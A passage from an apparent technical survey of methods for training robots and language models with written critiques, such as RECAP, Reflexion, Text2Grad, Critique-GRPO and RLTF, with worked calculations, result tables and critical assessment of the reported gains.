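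### Corrections combined with practice

HACO's cars learn only from what the person does and accepts, so nothing rewards them for driving better than the person. A robot that also learns from the results of its attempts could become faster and more reliable than its teacher. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence tried this with a large vision-language-action policy. Their training method, RECAP, starts from demonstrations. The robot then attempts a task many times, a label records whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert can take over by remote control to correct mistakes.

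A *value function* learns from all this data to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. The advantage of an action is the improvement over that prediction. Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps at one moment and 300 more after the robot has taken 50. The predicted total has fallen from 400 steps to 350, so the advantage is 50.

Amin and colleagues turn the advantage into a label, good or bad, and add it to the policy's input. They train the policy to reproduce all the recorded actions, including bad ones, given their labels. When the robot works on its own, the system supplies the label "good". They use labels because weighting the update by the advantage, as a policy gradient would, is difficult with their type of network, which doesn't readily give the probability of an action.

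For example, suppose that a gentle grip makes up 20% of the recorded actions in some situation and is good 90% of the time, while the usual grip makes up 80% and is good 40% of the time. Among the good actions, the share of the gentle grip is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = 0.36$$

The robot now uses the gentle grip 36% of the time instead of 20%. It can then collect new data with the improved policy and repeat the process. If an expert demonstrates a grip that the robot has never tried, that grip enters the data too, so the robot doesn't have to discover it by chance.

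On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These gains come from the demonstrations, practice and corrections together, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed. The failure rate counts attempts that did not succeed, so it could miss one in which the robot burned somebody but still finished making the coffee.

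*UniIntervene++* reduces the expert's work further. A second agent, which learns at the same time as the robot's policy, decides when to intervene, which action to take and when to return control. A person can still take over if needed for safety.

### Evidence that a robot is safe

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) survey safety in robots that handle objects over many steps. They distinguish formal guarantees from statistical evidence and from results that merely suggest a method helps. They warn against treating task success, higher capability or general robustness as direct evidence of safety. A robot can behave dangerously while completing its task, and an early mistake may cause harm only several steps later. They count reliability as evidence of safety only if researchers tie it to something specific, such as fewer hazards or unsafe states.

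By this standard, the halved failure rate in *π\*0.6* is evidence of capability. The violation counts for rules stated in words do concern safety, but they come from simulations with a few kinds of hazard, and the constrained training used there limits violations only on average.

The survey finds limited evidence for methods that make the policy itself choose safer actions, which is what training on corrections tries to do. It also notes that improving one part of a robot doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole. A delivery robot whose policy has learned perfectly to keep a metre from pedestrians can still hit a child if its camera software fails to detect them.

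Statistical evidence can be strong, but it takes many trials. If the delivery robot makes 1,000 independent trips without passing too close to anyone, one can be 95% confident that it passes too close on fewer than about 0.3% of trips. If it makes 10,000 trips a day, up to about 30 could still include a close pass. The calculation assumes that later trips resemble the tested ones and that the policy stays the same. The *Road Runner* agent, for example, was still learning when it found the corner where the Blocker failed, after millions of frames in which deaths had been rare.

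## Language models trained on written critiques, 2022 to 2025

Before researchers could teach a robot or a game-playing agent with sentences, they had to build something to interpret the sentences, such as a compiler for advice or a network that marked forbidden squares. A large language model already takes text as input, so a critique can go into its prompt along with the question and its first answer, and the model can then write a better answer. The remaining problem is to get the model to do better next time without a critique.

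In 2022, the largest models were much better than smaller ones at using critiques. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of GPT-3 on removing up to three named offensive words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A model with about 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.7% of the time, and the two smallest about 1%.

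### Imitating a revised answer

Scheurer and colleagues then used critiques to train GPT-3 to summarize Reddit posts. For each post, a model wrote a summary, and one of the researchers wrote down what was wrong with it. The model received the post, the summary and the critique, and wrote 20 revisions. A program picked the revision closest in meaning to the critique. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision x\* from the post c alone, by minimizing

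$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(x^* \mid c)$$

Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with only 100 critiques to the Reddit users' own summaries 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. But the test covered only 100 posts, and each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

A larger experiment followed a year later. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, paid annotators to work on 5,000 posts. For each post, an annotator criticized the most important shortcoming of one summary, chose between two others, and wrote an ideal summary. The data and the evaluations cost $40,000. This time the model wrote five revisions, and the system chose the one most likely to have followed the critique, according to the model itself.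 Evaluators compared the results with the annotators' ideal summaries:

| Model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revised summaries | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

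The annotators wrote much better summaries than the Reddit users had, so the drop from 51% to 31% doesn't mean that the method got worse. The standard errors are now about 1.7 points, so the lead over training on human summaries could still be due to chance.

The reward model in the last row learned from the annotators' choices between two summaries. When it picked the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following GPT-3, the result already beat every fine-tuned model. Here, the one-bit comparisons that critiques were supposed to improve on did more than the critiques, although the system had to write 64 summaries for every post. Using both worked best, which suggests that they carry different information. (The 50.8% comes from a separate evaluation, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.)

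It is also unclear how much the critiques themselves contributed. Evaluators preferred the revision to the original summary 59% of the time when the model tried again without a critique, and 64% of the time when it had one. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from trying again. The critique mattered more for fixing the fault the annotator had pointed out, which happened in 50% of revisions with a critique and 31% without. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on revisions written without critiques, which would have been a useful comparison.

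The choice of revision has a similar problem. Evaluators preferred the model's choice to a randomly chosen revision 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. They evidently liked longer summaries, which may explain some of the gains.

The selection method from 2022 did no better than chance on the new critiques. Scheurer and colleagues think this is because they had written the earlier critiques themselves and often described what the summary should contain, while the annotators' comments were more varied. In a study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, participants likewise needed instructions before their comments helped a grid-world learner.

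The method is related to reinforcement learning, and its reward is the model's estimate of whether a revision followed the critique. However, training only imitates the best revision and doesn't make the faulty first answer less likely. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the critique was right. If an annotator wrongly objects to a correct warning about a medicine, the system will prefer revisions that leave the warning out. Constitutional AI, also from 2022, used a similar procedure with critiques written by a model.

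### Asking for a good answer

A model that imitates only revisions learns nothing directly from the answers people rejected. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) includes both rejected and better answers in the training text. A typical example contains a question, the word "Bad" followed by a poor answer, and the word "Good" followed by a better one. The model learns to predict the tokens of the answers but not the comments, such as "Bad" and "Good". When the model is used, the prompt includes "Good", and the model continues with the kind of answer that followed this word in training.

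Good and bad answers to the same question are often nearly identical, so the model could do well in training by copying the first answer. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens. RECAP, the robot training method from Physical Intelligence, later used the same basic idea.

In dialogue, Liu and colleagues' method did better than RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Evaluators preferred the method's answers on helpfulness 33% of the time and RLHF's 26% of the time, with the rest ties. On harmlessness, the figures were 40% and 21%. But the evaluators judged replies inserted into existing conversations and did not talk to the models.

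However, Liu and colleagues generated the comments in these experiments from people's ratings, using templates such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary", instead of using real critiques. The comments therefore indicate only which answer people preferred. Evaluators preferred the model trained with the fuller wording in 15% of comparisons and the model trained with bare labels in 11%, and called the other 74% ties. The experiments support training on good and bad answers together, but they do not show whether an explanation of what was wrong would help.

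### Lessons kept in memory

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses written critiques to guide a language model's next attempt at a problem, without changing the model's weights. After each attempt, an evaluator, which can be a program or another copy of the model, scores the result. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. This reflection goes into a memory that forms part of the prompt for the next attempt. The agent solved 91% of the HumanEval coding benchmark.

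In one text-based household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug first, then looked for the lamp and failed. In a written reflection, it noted which desk the lamp was on and planned to go there first, and its second attempt succeeded. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks. An agent that could also retry but wrote no reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

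For programming problems, the agent writes its own tests to check its answers. Shinn and colleagues removed parts of this process on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Tests without reflections | 60% |
| Reflections without tests | 52% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

Each difference of 8 points is only four problems, but the pattern makes sense. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct, so it went on to make harmful changes. Bad tests are also a problem. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the method lowered the success rate from 80% to 77%, and about 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval. A written reflection evidently helps little without a reliable signal that something needs fixing.

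The method also did not improve a weaker model, which solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without it. Nor did it improve results on an online shopping task, where the agent's reflections were unhelpful.

The memory usually holds one to three reflections. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses a limit of three and drops the oldest first. A delivery robot with such a memory would lose the warning about the child after three more reflections. *Re-ReST* (2024) avoids this by fine-tuning the agent. It first trains a model to reflect on failed attempts and revise them, then fine-tunes the agent on these revisions and on data the agent generated itself.

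### Critiques turned into token scores

Reinforcement learning can also use a critique to locate the error. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the critique to decide which tokens to reward or penalize.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first criticized answers and quoted the phrases that were good or poor according to its critique. In one example, it criticized a summary for omitting a writer's fear of rejection. It marked "200 page unpublished novel" as good and "first time author" as poor, presumably because the second phrase took up space that could have gone to the fear of rejection. For code, GPT-4o also received the test results and any error message.

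A smaller model with 8 billion parameters then trained on these examples to write both the critique and the list of phrases. It serves as the reward model. A program finds each quoted phrase in the answer and gives its tokens a score δ of +1 or −1. All other tokens get 0. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\sum_t \delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the token at position t and x is the prompt. This is the usual policy gradient with a separate weight for each token.

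In practice, Wang and colleagues train with PPO, which also passes some of the credit or blame back to earlier tokens. Leaving out PPO's value estimate and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and using a typical decay factor of 0.95, the advantage is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} 0.95^{\,k-t}\,\delta_k$$

Suppose a critique marks only one phrase, a faulty one of five tokens. The phrase's first token gets an advantage of −4.5, and a token 20 places before that gets −1.6. Tokens after the phrase get 0. The critique therefore focuses the update, but tokens before the faulty phrase are penalized too. This is reasonable when an earlier choice led to the error, but it can also penalize a correct line of code just before the faulty one.

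Wang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary PPO, which used one score per answer, and with imitation of revised answers:

| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (average of four tests) | Open-ended questions (AlpacaEval) | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.2 | 62.5 | 32.4 | 82.7 |
| Imitating revised answers | 25.9 | 62.3 | 30.1 | 80.9 |
| Text2Grad without reasoning | 27.5 | 59.2 | 28.6 | 83.1 |
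| Text2Grad | 29.1 | 66.1 | 34.7 | 84.4 |

ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human summary. Text2Grad did best on every measure, but its lead over PPO is modest. The paper's text overstates the lead in places, for example by reporting a gain of 6.7 points on ROUGE-L when its own results give 2.9. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval with 164 problems, the gain of 0.6 points amounts to one more problem solved. Imitating answers that had been revised using critiques did no better than PPO on any of the four measures.

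One objection to Text2Grad is that it still converts critiques into numbers. The policy never receives the critique itself, so any advice on how to fix the error is lost. The severity of the error can be lost too, since a dangerous dose and a clumsy phrase can both get −1.

Explaining its judgement first does seem to help GPT-4o produce more useful scores. When it marked phrases without an explanation, the policy did worse on every measure and fell below PPO on code and open-ended questions. The result is weaker evidence for using critiques to train the policy, because the policy receives only scores in both versions.

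The reward model can also mark the wrong tokens as poor. For code, 84% of the tokens it marked as poor were also marked by GPT-4o. For open-ended questions, only 46% were, and the reward model found just 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. These percentages measure the reward model's accuracy only if GPT-4o's labels are right.

### A critic that writes its evaluations

The critiques described so far concern completed answers or attempts. An agent with many steps ahead also needs an estimate of where its next action is likely to lead. A value function normally expresses this estimate as a number. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the number with a written evaluation.

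For the delivery robot, an ordinary value function might give 1 for going straight and 0.4 for the wide arc. A written one could describe going straight as on time but close to the child, and the arc as clear of her but often late. Anyone reading this would know what to improve and could, for example, look for a path that is both clear and fast.

A later paper with the same title, *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses language models to update the written evaluations:

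$$V^L(s) = G_1\Big(\big\{\,G_2\big(d_k,\; V^L(s'_k)\big)\,\big\}_{k=1}^{K}\Big)$$

Here d_k describes one possible step from state s, and V^L(s'_k) is the written evaluation of the state it leads to. The language model G₂ combines these two texts, which replaces adding a reward to the next state's value. G₁ then summarizes the K results, which replaces averaging. The value model trains on the summaries. To improve the policy, another language model compares the evaluations of several actions, chooses among them and gives a reason. The policy trains on that choice.

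Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, object that this requires fitting many attempts or actions into one prompt, which becomes impractical for long tasks. Their method uses a single language model with different prompts. The model predicts, in a short summary, what will happen after an action. To train this prediction, the system takes one recorded step, has the model predict what follows from there, and combines the two into a target. The model learns to produce that target without seeing the recorded step. Because this training needs only single steps, the system can reuse data from earlier versions of the policy.

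Next, the model uses its prediction to write a critique of the action, then revises the action in response. The policy learns to produce the revised action directly. This last step is much like Scheurer and colleagues' method, except that the model writes the critique itself, before the action has had any consequences.

In one customer service task, a customer wanted to exchange a couple of items, but the rules allowed only one change per order. The agent was about to exchange the first item. According to the critique, a second exchange would then fail, so the revised action was to ask whether anything else needed changing.

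Hong and colleagues tested two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The airline tasks were a test of transfer, since the agents had trained only on retail ones:

| Model and method | Hard maths problems | Game of 20 questions | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO | 52.3% | 17.2% | 31% | 14% |
| 7B, GRPO | 52.5% | 18.4% | 32% | 11% |
| 7B, Natural Language Reinforcement Learning | 53.4% | 25.8% | 25% | 16% |
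| 7B, Natural Language Actor-Critic | 56.2% | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |
| 32B, PPO | 73.4% | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| 32B, GRPO | 71.8% | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| 32B, Natural Language Reinforcement Learning | 71.5% | 31.8% | 44% | 31% |
| 32B, Natural Language Actor-Critic | 72.7% | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

The gains are clear for the smaller model. With the larger one, the method still did well at 20 questions, but it led PPO by only 2 to 4 points in customer service, on tests of 500 tasks, and did not lead in maths. A maths problem is a single step in this setup, so there is little future to predict. The older method did poorly in customer service, apparently because its written values were almost always positive and so did little to help choose between actions.

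Hong and colleagues also tried a version that revised its actions after reading up to four earlier attempts instead of a critique. With the smaller model, it did as well in maths but won only 12% of the games of 20 questions and completed 24% of the retail tasks. The gains on tasks with many steps therefore seem to come from the written predictions. These predictions depend on the model's ability to generate plausible futures, which Hong and colleagues expect to fail when tasks become too complex.

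A written value can describe harm that the reward ignores, but the method may not act on it. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the fully trained critic ranks actions in the same order as their expected task reward. For the delivery robot, such a critic would still rank going straight highest, even if it described the near miss well. A pretrained model might still produce an objection to the near miss, but that objection would come from its earlier training, not from the reward.

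In customer service, an agent scored 1 only if it made the correct changes to the database and broke none of the company's guidelines. Because this single score covers both requirements, it does not show whether the smaller model's improvement from 31% to 42% in retail came from better service, fewer broken guidelines or both.

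## Critiques combined with checkable task rewards

For many maths and programming tasks, a program can compute a *checkable reward* of 1 or 0 by comparing the answer with a known one or running tests on the code. On hard problems, every answer in a GRPO group often fails, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers, the probability that all eight are wrong is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In 2025, researchers began to use written critiques to help models learn from these groups.

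In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first examined the limits of ordinary training by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on maths problems. Its scores levelled off after 120 steps, and neither longer training nor eight times as many problems made much difference. The trained model still failed 29% of its training problems on all four attempts.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the model its wrong answers to these problems and asked it to revise them. The model solved 7% of the problems when told only that its answer was incorrect, and adding the correct final answer made no difference. It solved 55% when given a step-by-step critique written by a language model. Most of this improvement came from the critique, since the 7% indicates how many it could solve just by trying again.

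Locating an error can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. If a solution has ten steps with five options each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible solutions. A learner told only whether the whole solution is correct may have to try a large share of them. If a critique identifies the first wrong step each time, the learner can fix the steps in order and needs at most about 50 tries. If the critique also gives the right step, about ten are enough. Zhang and colleagues state this as a general result, which depends on the critiques being correct.

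### Adding a revision to the group

Critique-GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them as usual. If none is correct, the model receives each answer with its critique and writes a revision. The system adds a few revisions to the group, taking correct ones first, and measures every advantage against the mean reward of the enlarged group. With eight wrong answers and one correct revision, the mean reward is 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.89 and each wrong answer gets −0.11.

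The update trains the model to produce the revision from the question alone, as Scheurer and colleagues did with their summaries. A good revision contains steps that the model would rarely take without the critique, and these are the ones worth learning. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the usual probability ratio for each token of a revision with

$$\rho = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}$$

where p is the token's current probability given the question alone, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Differentiating gives each token a weight of pγ/(p + γ)² in the update. With γ = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.25. A token with a probability of 0.9, which the model hardly needs to learn, gets 0.09.

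The table below gives average scores on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge. Dr. GRPO is the variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict only | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict and correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

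The paper's summary highlights gains of 15 to 22 points for Qwen models over untrained models. The gain over Dr. GRPO is about 4 points. A little under half of that gain appears when the feedback is only a verdict, and the content of the critique accounts for the remaining 2 points or so.

More than four-fifths of Qwen2.5-7B's average gain also comes from two small tests, AMC 2023 (40 competition problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems). On AMC 2023, its score rose from 40% to 62.5%, a difference of nine problems. The gain on the other six tests averages 1 point.

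Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. Training on one random revision per question raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions added 0.7, and the new token weights added 3.1. The weights apply only to revisions, but how the model trains on a revision evidently matters a great deal. When it trains on them matters too. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct revisions of its remaining failures only after GRPO had finished, it averaged 43.2%.

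### Pooling failed attempts

Critique-GRPO revises each failed answer separately. GOLF, the method in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), instead puts all the failed answers to a question into one prompt with their critiques. A revision can then combine their good parts, such as the right approach from an answer with an arithmetic mistake and the correct arithmetic from an answer that calculated the wrong quantity. If every answer in the group fails, GOLF replaces one with a correct revision. It also trains the model to revise, so that later revisions improve.

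Huang and colleagues tested each kind of feedback by leaving it out. In maths, scores fell by 6.6% without the model's other failed attempts and by 4.9% without the critiques. On open-ended chat tasks, scores fell by 12.2% without the attempts and by 18.9% without the critiques. The failed attempts were slightly more useful than the critiques in maths, but less useful in chat. Chat scores were lower when the system added a revision to every group of attempts instead of only to failed groups.

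Huang and colleagues report that, on chat tasks, GOLF is about 2.2 times as sample-efficient as training on scores alone. In those tasks, a 235-billion-parameter model supplied both the rewards and the critiques for an 8-billion-parameter learner. On programming tasks, where tests check the answers, GOLF was 1.5 times as sample-efficient. Both figures count training steps. Most of the saving may disappear if one counts generated answers instead, because GOLF generates a second group of answers for each question.

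With Qwen3-8B, GOLF beat GRPO by 2 to 4 points on six tests with checkable rewards, covering maths, programming and following instructions. Critique-GRPO, which Huang and colleagues ran with the same model, averaged 57.0% on the three maths tests, compared with 57.2% for GRPO and 60.3% for GOLF. Critique-GRPO may have done no better than GRPO because the critiques in these maths experiments relied on the correct answer rather than on a step-by-step explanation.

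### Training with feedback, testing without it

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* calls its version of the problem RLTF. During training, a judge critiques the model's first answer and the model writes a second. After training, the model receives no critique, so only its first answer counts.

The obvious approach is to treat the exchange as one two-turn task and maximize the sum of the two rewards. This teaches the model to revise. But rewarding the second answer makes it more likely given the question, the first answer and the critique, which may do little to improve answers written from the question alone. In most of the RLTF experiments, the exchange ended as soon as an answer was correct. Unless training discounts the second reward, a wrong answer followed by a correct revision then earns the same total of 1 as a correct first answer, so the model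 has no incentive to be right the first time.

RLTF's *self-distillation* uses the second answers to train the model's response to the bare question x₀. If y₀ and y₁ are first and second answers and R is the reward, the update for a group of N is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{1,i}\mid x_0), \qquad A_i = R(y_{1,i}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_{0,j})$$

The model trains on this together with the ordinary two-turn reward.

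An unbiased update would also need the importance-sampling weight, which is the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token. If every token in a 500-token answer is 2% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and an occasional answer with a weight near 1 would dominate the update. The researchers therefore leave the weight out and accept some bias. Versions that kept it but limited its size were unstable and did worse.

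The baseline in A_i is the average score of the first answers. The usual choice in GRPO would be the average score of the second answers, but that fails when critiques work well. Suppose that each of eight revisions succeeds 95% of the time. The probability that all eight get the same score is

$$0.95^8 + 0.05^8 \approx 0.66$$

so about 66% of groups would give no signal, even though nearly all the revisions are correct and the first answers may all be wrong. The first-answer baseline restores the signal. If one of the eight first answers was correct, the baseline is 0.125, and every correct revision gets an advantage of 0.875. As the first answers improve, the baseline rises and the advantage shrinks. It reaches 0 when all the first answers are correct and the model no longer needs the revisions.

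In tests on logic puzzles and maths, this baseline did better than the average of the second answers. Imitating the correct revisions did worse than either, perhaps because the model learns nothing from failed revisions.

### Predicting the critique

RLTF's other method adds an auxiliary loss that trains the model to predict the judge's critique of its answer, just as the delivery robot could be trained to predict the parent's comment. A template asks the model to write the critique. Training maximizes J, the expected sum of the rewards over both turns, minus this loss times a weight λ. The loss treats the answer as fixed, so training can't reduce it by making the model give answers whose critiques are easy to predict.

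The two terms have very different scales. If the model gives each token of a 200-token critique a probability of 0.4, the loss for that critique is 183, while J can't exceed 2. Training therefore needs a small λ or a loss averaged over tokens. Otherwise the model would mostly learn to imitate the judge.

The researchers argue that predicting critiques can lead to better answers because critiques provide information when rewards are rare. If a model succeeds with probability ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε answers to estimate even one component of the reward gradient reliably. On one puzzle, the untrained model succeeded 0.1% of the time, so it would need roughly 1,000 answers, each of which would come with a critique. Their analysis also suggests that rare rewards develop only a few of the network's internal features, while predicting critiques can develop others. The analysis assumes a simplified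 policy and answers from the untrained model, so at best it describes the start of training.

A model trained this way can also criticize its own answers after training. The researchers let it do so for up to five rounds on puzzles and maths problems. Its accuracy improved more than that of models trained without the prediction loss, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Results on puzzles and maths

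The learner in these experiments was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion wrote the critiques. In Knights and Knaves, some characters always tell the truth and others always lie, and the solver has to work out which are which. All the scores are for first answers without feedback:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
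|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path were very large. The researchers point out that the training and test puzzles are alike, so lessons from a critique of one puzzle apply directly to the next. Some critiques also stopped the model from repeating an error, such as declaring every problem impossible. In maths, the gains over GRPO were only 2 to 4 points, which on AIME 2024 is about one problem.

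The researchers conclude that ordinary two-turn training does little for first answers, and four of the five rows support this. On Binary Matrix, however, it reached 95% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for GRPO, so the new methods had little room to improve on it.

In another test, the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. With ordinary two-turn training, the replacement hardly affected first answers on Knights and Knaves, because the model had learned little from the critiques about how to answer on the first try.

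### When every revision succeeds

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) requests feedback only when all eight of the model's answers to a question have failed. GPT-4o receives the failed answers and writes one comment that names the main problem and suggests a fix. The model then writes eight new answers with this comment inserted into its reasoning. If those all fail too, the model gets one more round.

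If some of the new answers are correct, GRPO compares them within the group. If all of them are, their advantages are zero, just as with RLTF's revisions. RLTF deals with this by changing the baseline, while MulFeRL pairs each correct answer y⁺ with a failed answer y⁻ from the previous round and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\tau\big[s(y^+) - s(y^-) - m\big]\Big)$$

Here s(y) is the log of the ratio between a token's probability under the current model and its probability under a fixed reference model, averaged over the answer's tokens. The constant τ sets how steep the loss is, and m sets how far apart the two scores should be. The loss works like the one for reward models, except that it compares the scores of answers from different rounds and trains the policy directly.

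With Qwen2.5-7B, MulFeRL averaged 46.3% on the eight tests that Zhang and colleagues used, compared with 39.6% for GRPO and 42.8% for Critique-GRPO. It scored 78.7% on MATH500, but this fell to 76.1% without the comparison between rounds and to 70.8% without the new attempts.

These results are hard to reconcile with RLTF's argument. MulFeRL also trains the model on new answers with the comment in context, yet its first answers, written without a comment, improved a lot. Inserting the comment into the reasoning may help, but when Li and colleagues put it in the ordinary prompt instead, the MATH500 score fell by only 1 point.

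MulFeRL also uses more computing time than the other reinforcement learning methods, since a failed question can require 16 more answers. Li and colleagues trained all the methods for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show which one performs best with the same computing time.

In the same experiment, RLTF's feedback prediction averaged 39.1%, slightly below GRPO. All four feedback methods come out ahead in their own papers, but Critique-GRPO and feedback prediction each did not outperform GRPO in at least one experiment by other researchers. The settings differ, but gains of a few points need independent confirmation.

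### Teaching by a stronger model

RLTF's judge had about 29 times as many parameters as the learner. A critique from such a model can contain a corrected step or the key idea of a solution, so the learner may improve because it is gradually learning from a better model, which GRPO doesn't provide. The test with a bare verdict can't rule this out, because it removes the larger model's knowledge along with the explanation.

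Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on this question. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on critiques from four models and averaged its scores on the eight tests. Training with GRPO, which uses no critiques, gave an average of 61.2%.

| Source of the critiques | Feedback prediction | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| The learner itself, before training | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
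| GPT-4o mini | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

With critiques from the untrained learner, feedback prediction fell below GRPO and Critique-GRPO only matched it. Their advantage in this experiment depended entirely on a stronger critic, as did that of SDPO, a self-teacher method. MulFeRL kept 4.4 points of its 7.1-point lead with the untrained learner's critiques, but lost all of it when the critiques came from the smallest model, even though failed questions still got extra attempts. Extra attempts are evidently not enough without useful critiques, although poor critiques may also do harm.

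Zhang and colleagues had better results with self-criticism. When Qwen3-8B trained on its own critiques, it averaged 68.1%, almost the same as the 68.3% in their main experiment and 4.4 points more than GRPO. Small tests again account for much of the gain. The paper's summary reports a 16.7-point improvement over GRPO on AIME 2024, but the detailed results for single answers show 10 points, or three problems.

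A critic's training can matter more than its size. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on critiques from a model of the same size that other researchers had fine-tuned to write critiques. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.0% with these critiques, compared with 47.1% with critiques from GPT-4o and 46.8% with critiques from Llama 3.1 405B.

The gains don't seem to come from having better solutions to copy, either. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.0% after fine-tuning on expert solutions, well below GRPO, but that comparison also replaces reinforcement learning with imitation. A more direct test would add complete solutions written by the stronger model to the failed groups, instead of the learner's revisions. The main comparisons in these papers don't include this test.

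A critic can also help by supplying information the learner lacks. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a weaker model was given the correct answer and wrote revisions. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6% after training on these revisions, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. GOLF's maths gains also came with feedback based on the correct answer. Feedback that draws on the answer can apparently raise a learner's score by a few points, even without a better teacher.

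*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) applies the approach to product recommendations. The model receives codes for the items a customer has chosen, in order, and suggests the next item. The reward is highest when the suggestion matches what the customer actually chose. During training, a language model plays the customer and writes a rating and a review of each suggestion. The recommender then makes a second suggestion, and GRPO trains it on both. Chen and colleagues report better accuracy and ranking on three sets of Amazon reviews, so the approach is not limited to maths and code. However, the simulated customer also sees the real customer's past ratings and other people's reviews of the suggested item, which are not in the recommender's prompt. The improvement may come more from this extra information than from the written feedback.

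### Critiques of successful attempts

Most of these methods use a critique only to increase task reward. Suppose the delivery robot makes eight trips, all on time, but passes close to the child on each. Critique-GRPO, GOLF and MulFeRL would not use the parent's comment, because no trip failed.

RLTF's self-distillation would normally end the exchange after a successful trip. If the exchange continued, the baseline would be 1. A revised trip that crosses the road earlier would also earn 1, so its advantage would be 0 and the robot would learn nothing from it. A revised trip that takes the safer, wide arc and arrives late would earn 0, so its advantage would be −1 and training would make that route less likely. Feedback prediction wouldn't reward the robot for keeping its distance either.

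The comment could change the robot's behaviour if the check included near misses, so that a trip got a reward of 1 only when the robot arrived on time and kept its distance. All eight trips would then fail. The parent's comment could lead to a revised trip in which the robot crosses the road earlier and meets both conditions, and this trip would get a positive advantage.

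## The feedback-informed model as its own teacher

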